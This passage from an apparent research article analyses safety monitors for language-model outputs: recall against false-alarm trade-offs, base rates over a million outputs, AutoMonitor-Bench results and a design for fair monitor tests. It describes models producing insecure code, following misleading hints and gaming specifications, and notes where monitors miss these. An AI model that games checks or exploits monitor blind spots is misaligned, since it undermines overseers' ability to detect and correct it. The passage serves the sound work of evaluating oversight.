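When the monitored model is updated, operators can collect a few hundred harmless outputs from the new version and reset the threshold before relying on it. Changing the scoring model requires the same steps. Between updates, a sudden rise or fall in the share of flagged traffic may mean the threshold is out of date.

### A million outputs

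The best monitor on the MOOD benchmark combined a guard model, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, and had an average recall of 45.7%. If a service produced a million outputs and 100 were harmful, this monitor would catch about 46 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, or about 10,000, so a reviewer would find about one harmful output in every 220 alarms.

Suppose that 1% of the harmless traffic is in a language new to the monitor, and that the monitor flags 97.8% of it, as it did with Swahili. That adds about 9,800 false alarms to the 9,900 from the rest of the traffic, nearly doubling the total to about 19,700. The reviewer then finds one harmful output in about 430 alarms.

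Without the Mahalanobis distance, the guard model with perplexity would catch 43 harmful outputs on the same traffic and raise about 11,000 false alarms, at the rates that Feng and colleagues measured. It would raise fewer false alarms than the more complex monitor because it flagged only 10.9% of the Swahili conversations. The more complex monitor would catch about three more harmful outputs but raise 8,700 more false alarms. It has higher average recall on MOOD, but a service with many languages might reasonably choose the simpler monitor, at least until it has added harmless examples from each language.

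Feng and colleagues also report the simpler monitor's recall at other thresholds. The following results are for a million outputs, excluding the unfamiliar language.

| False alarm rate | Recall | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36.0% | 36 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 43 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 48.2% | 48 | 20,000 |

Moving from 1% to 2% catches five more harmful outputs and adds 10,000 false alarms.

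Bayes' rule gives the strength of a single alarm. The odds that a flagged output is harmful are the odds before the alarm, multiplied by the recall and divided by the false alarm rate:

$$\frac{100}{999{,}900} \times \frac{0.457}{0.01} \approx \frac{1}{219}$$

An alarm multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by about 46, which makes it very useful for deciding what to review first. Yet more than 99% of flagged outputs are still harmless, so an alarm alone can't justify suspending a user or concluding that a model lied. For an alarm to be right more often than wrong at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to be below 0.0046%. Confirming a rate that low would take about 65,500 independent safe outputs by Gao's formula, and recall would almost certainly fall at such a strict threshold.

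A second monitor can greatly reduce the number of flagged outputs that a person has to read. Suppose a judge model reads all 10,000 or so, recognises 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A person would then have about 37 harmful outputs and 100 harmless ones to read, and the judge would have read only 1% of the traffic. These figures assume that the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because text that is strange to one model may be strange to the other.

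### Misses and false alarms in judge models

The same trade-off applies to the judge. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of answers. Each pair contains two answers to the same task, one with misbehaviour and one without, so a monitor can't succeed by recognising the subject. The misbehaviour includes insecure code, reasoning that follows a misleading hint, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work will be checked.

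The monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. The correlation is only moderate because some monitors were worse than others on both. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the least, while GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast had the fewest false alarms.

Changing the prompt mostly reduced either missed problems or false alarms while increasing the other. Asking for a quotation as evidence made monitors miss fewer safety violations but flag many more harmless answers. It helped little with answers swayed by a hint, perhaps because no single sentence in them is clearly wrong.

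Training helped only with the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of secure code. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%. Even a 3% false alarm rate is a problem when misbehaviour is rare. Half of the benchmark's answers contain misbehaviour, but in the million outputs above, that rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms for 100 real cases.

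### What a fair test would include

A test of monitoring between models should report a separate table for each type of failure, with a row for each writer and a column for each monitor. Each cell should give the monitor's recall at a threshold fixed in advance and its false alarm rate on that writer's harmless outputs. Overall averages can hide large differences between tasks. At Gao's 5% threshold, for example, every correct alarm came from tasks in one application, Slack.

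Earlier results suggest what text the test should contain.

| Test material | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| Writers that played no part in training or calibration | The monitor has learned one writer's habits |
| Human answers to the same prompts, both good and bad | It reacts to authorship instead of harm |
| Harmless text in new languages, formats and subjects | It treats anything strange as dangerous |
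| Failures the writer produced itself, and similar ones inserted into conversations | Results on inserted text don't carry over to real use |
| Harmful and harmless answers to the same task | It recognises the subject instead of the failure |
| Writers stronger than the scoring model | It works only when the overseer knows more |

The comparison should also include simple baselines, such as text length, a word-based classifier and a guard model. On AgentDojo, adding activations to a monitor that used only the visible text gave no improvement at the low false alarm rates that matter. The choice between monitors should also depend on recall at those rates. In one exploratory run on a different task, predicting refusals, Gao trained a probe specifically for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall with false alarms limited to 10% rose from 77.8% to 81.1%.

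The hardest part is finding enough failures. Gao's main probe caught two of 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit, which is compatible with a true recall from 0.6% to 17.8%. Estimating a recall near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 385 independent failures of each type. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a company would have to check nearly four million ordinary outputs to find that many, even if every failure were of the same type. Most tests will therefore have to rely partly on failures that researchers provoke or insert, and use a smaller set of real ones to check whether the results agree.
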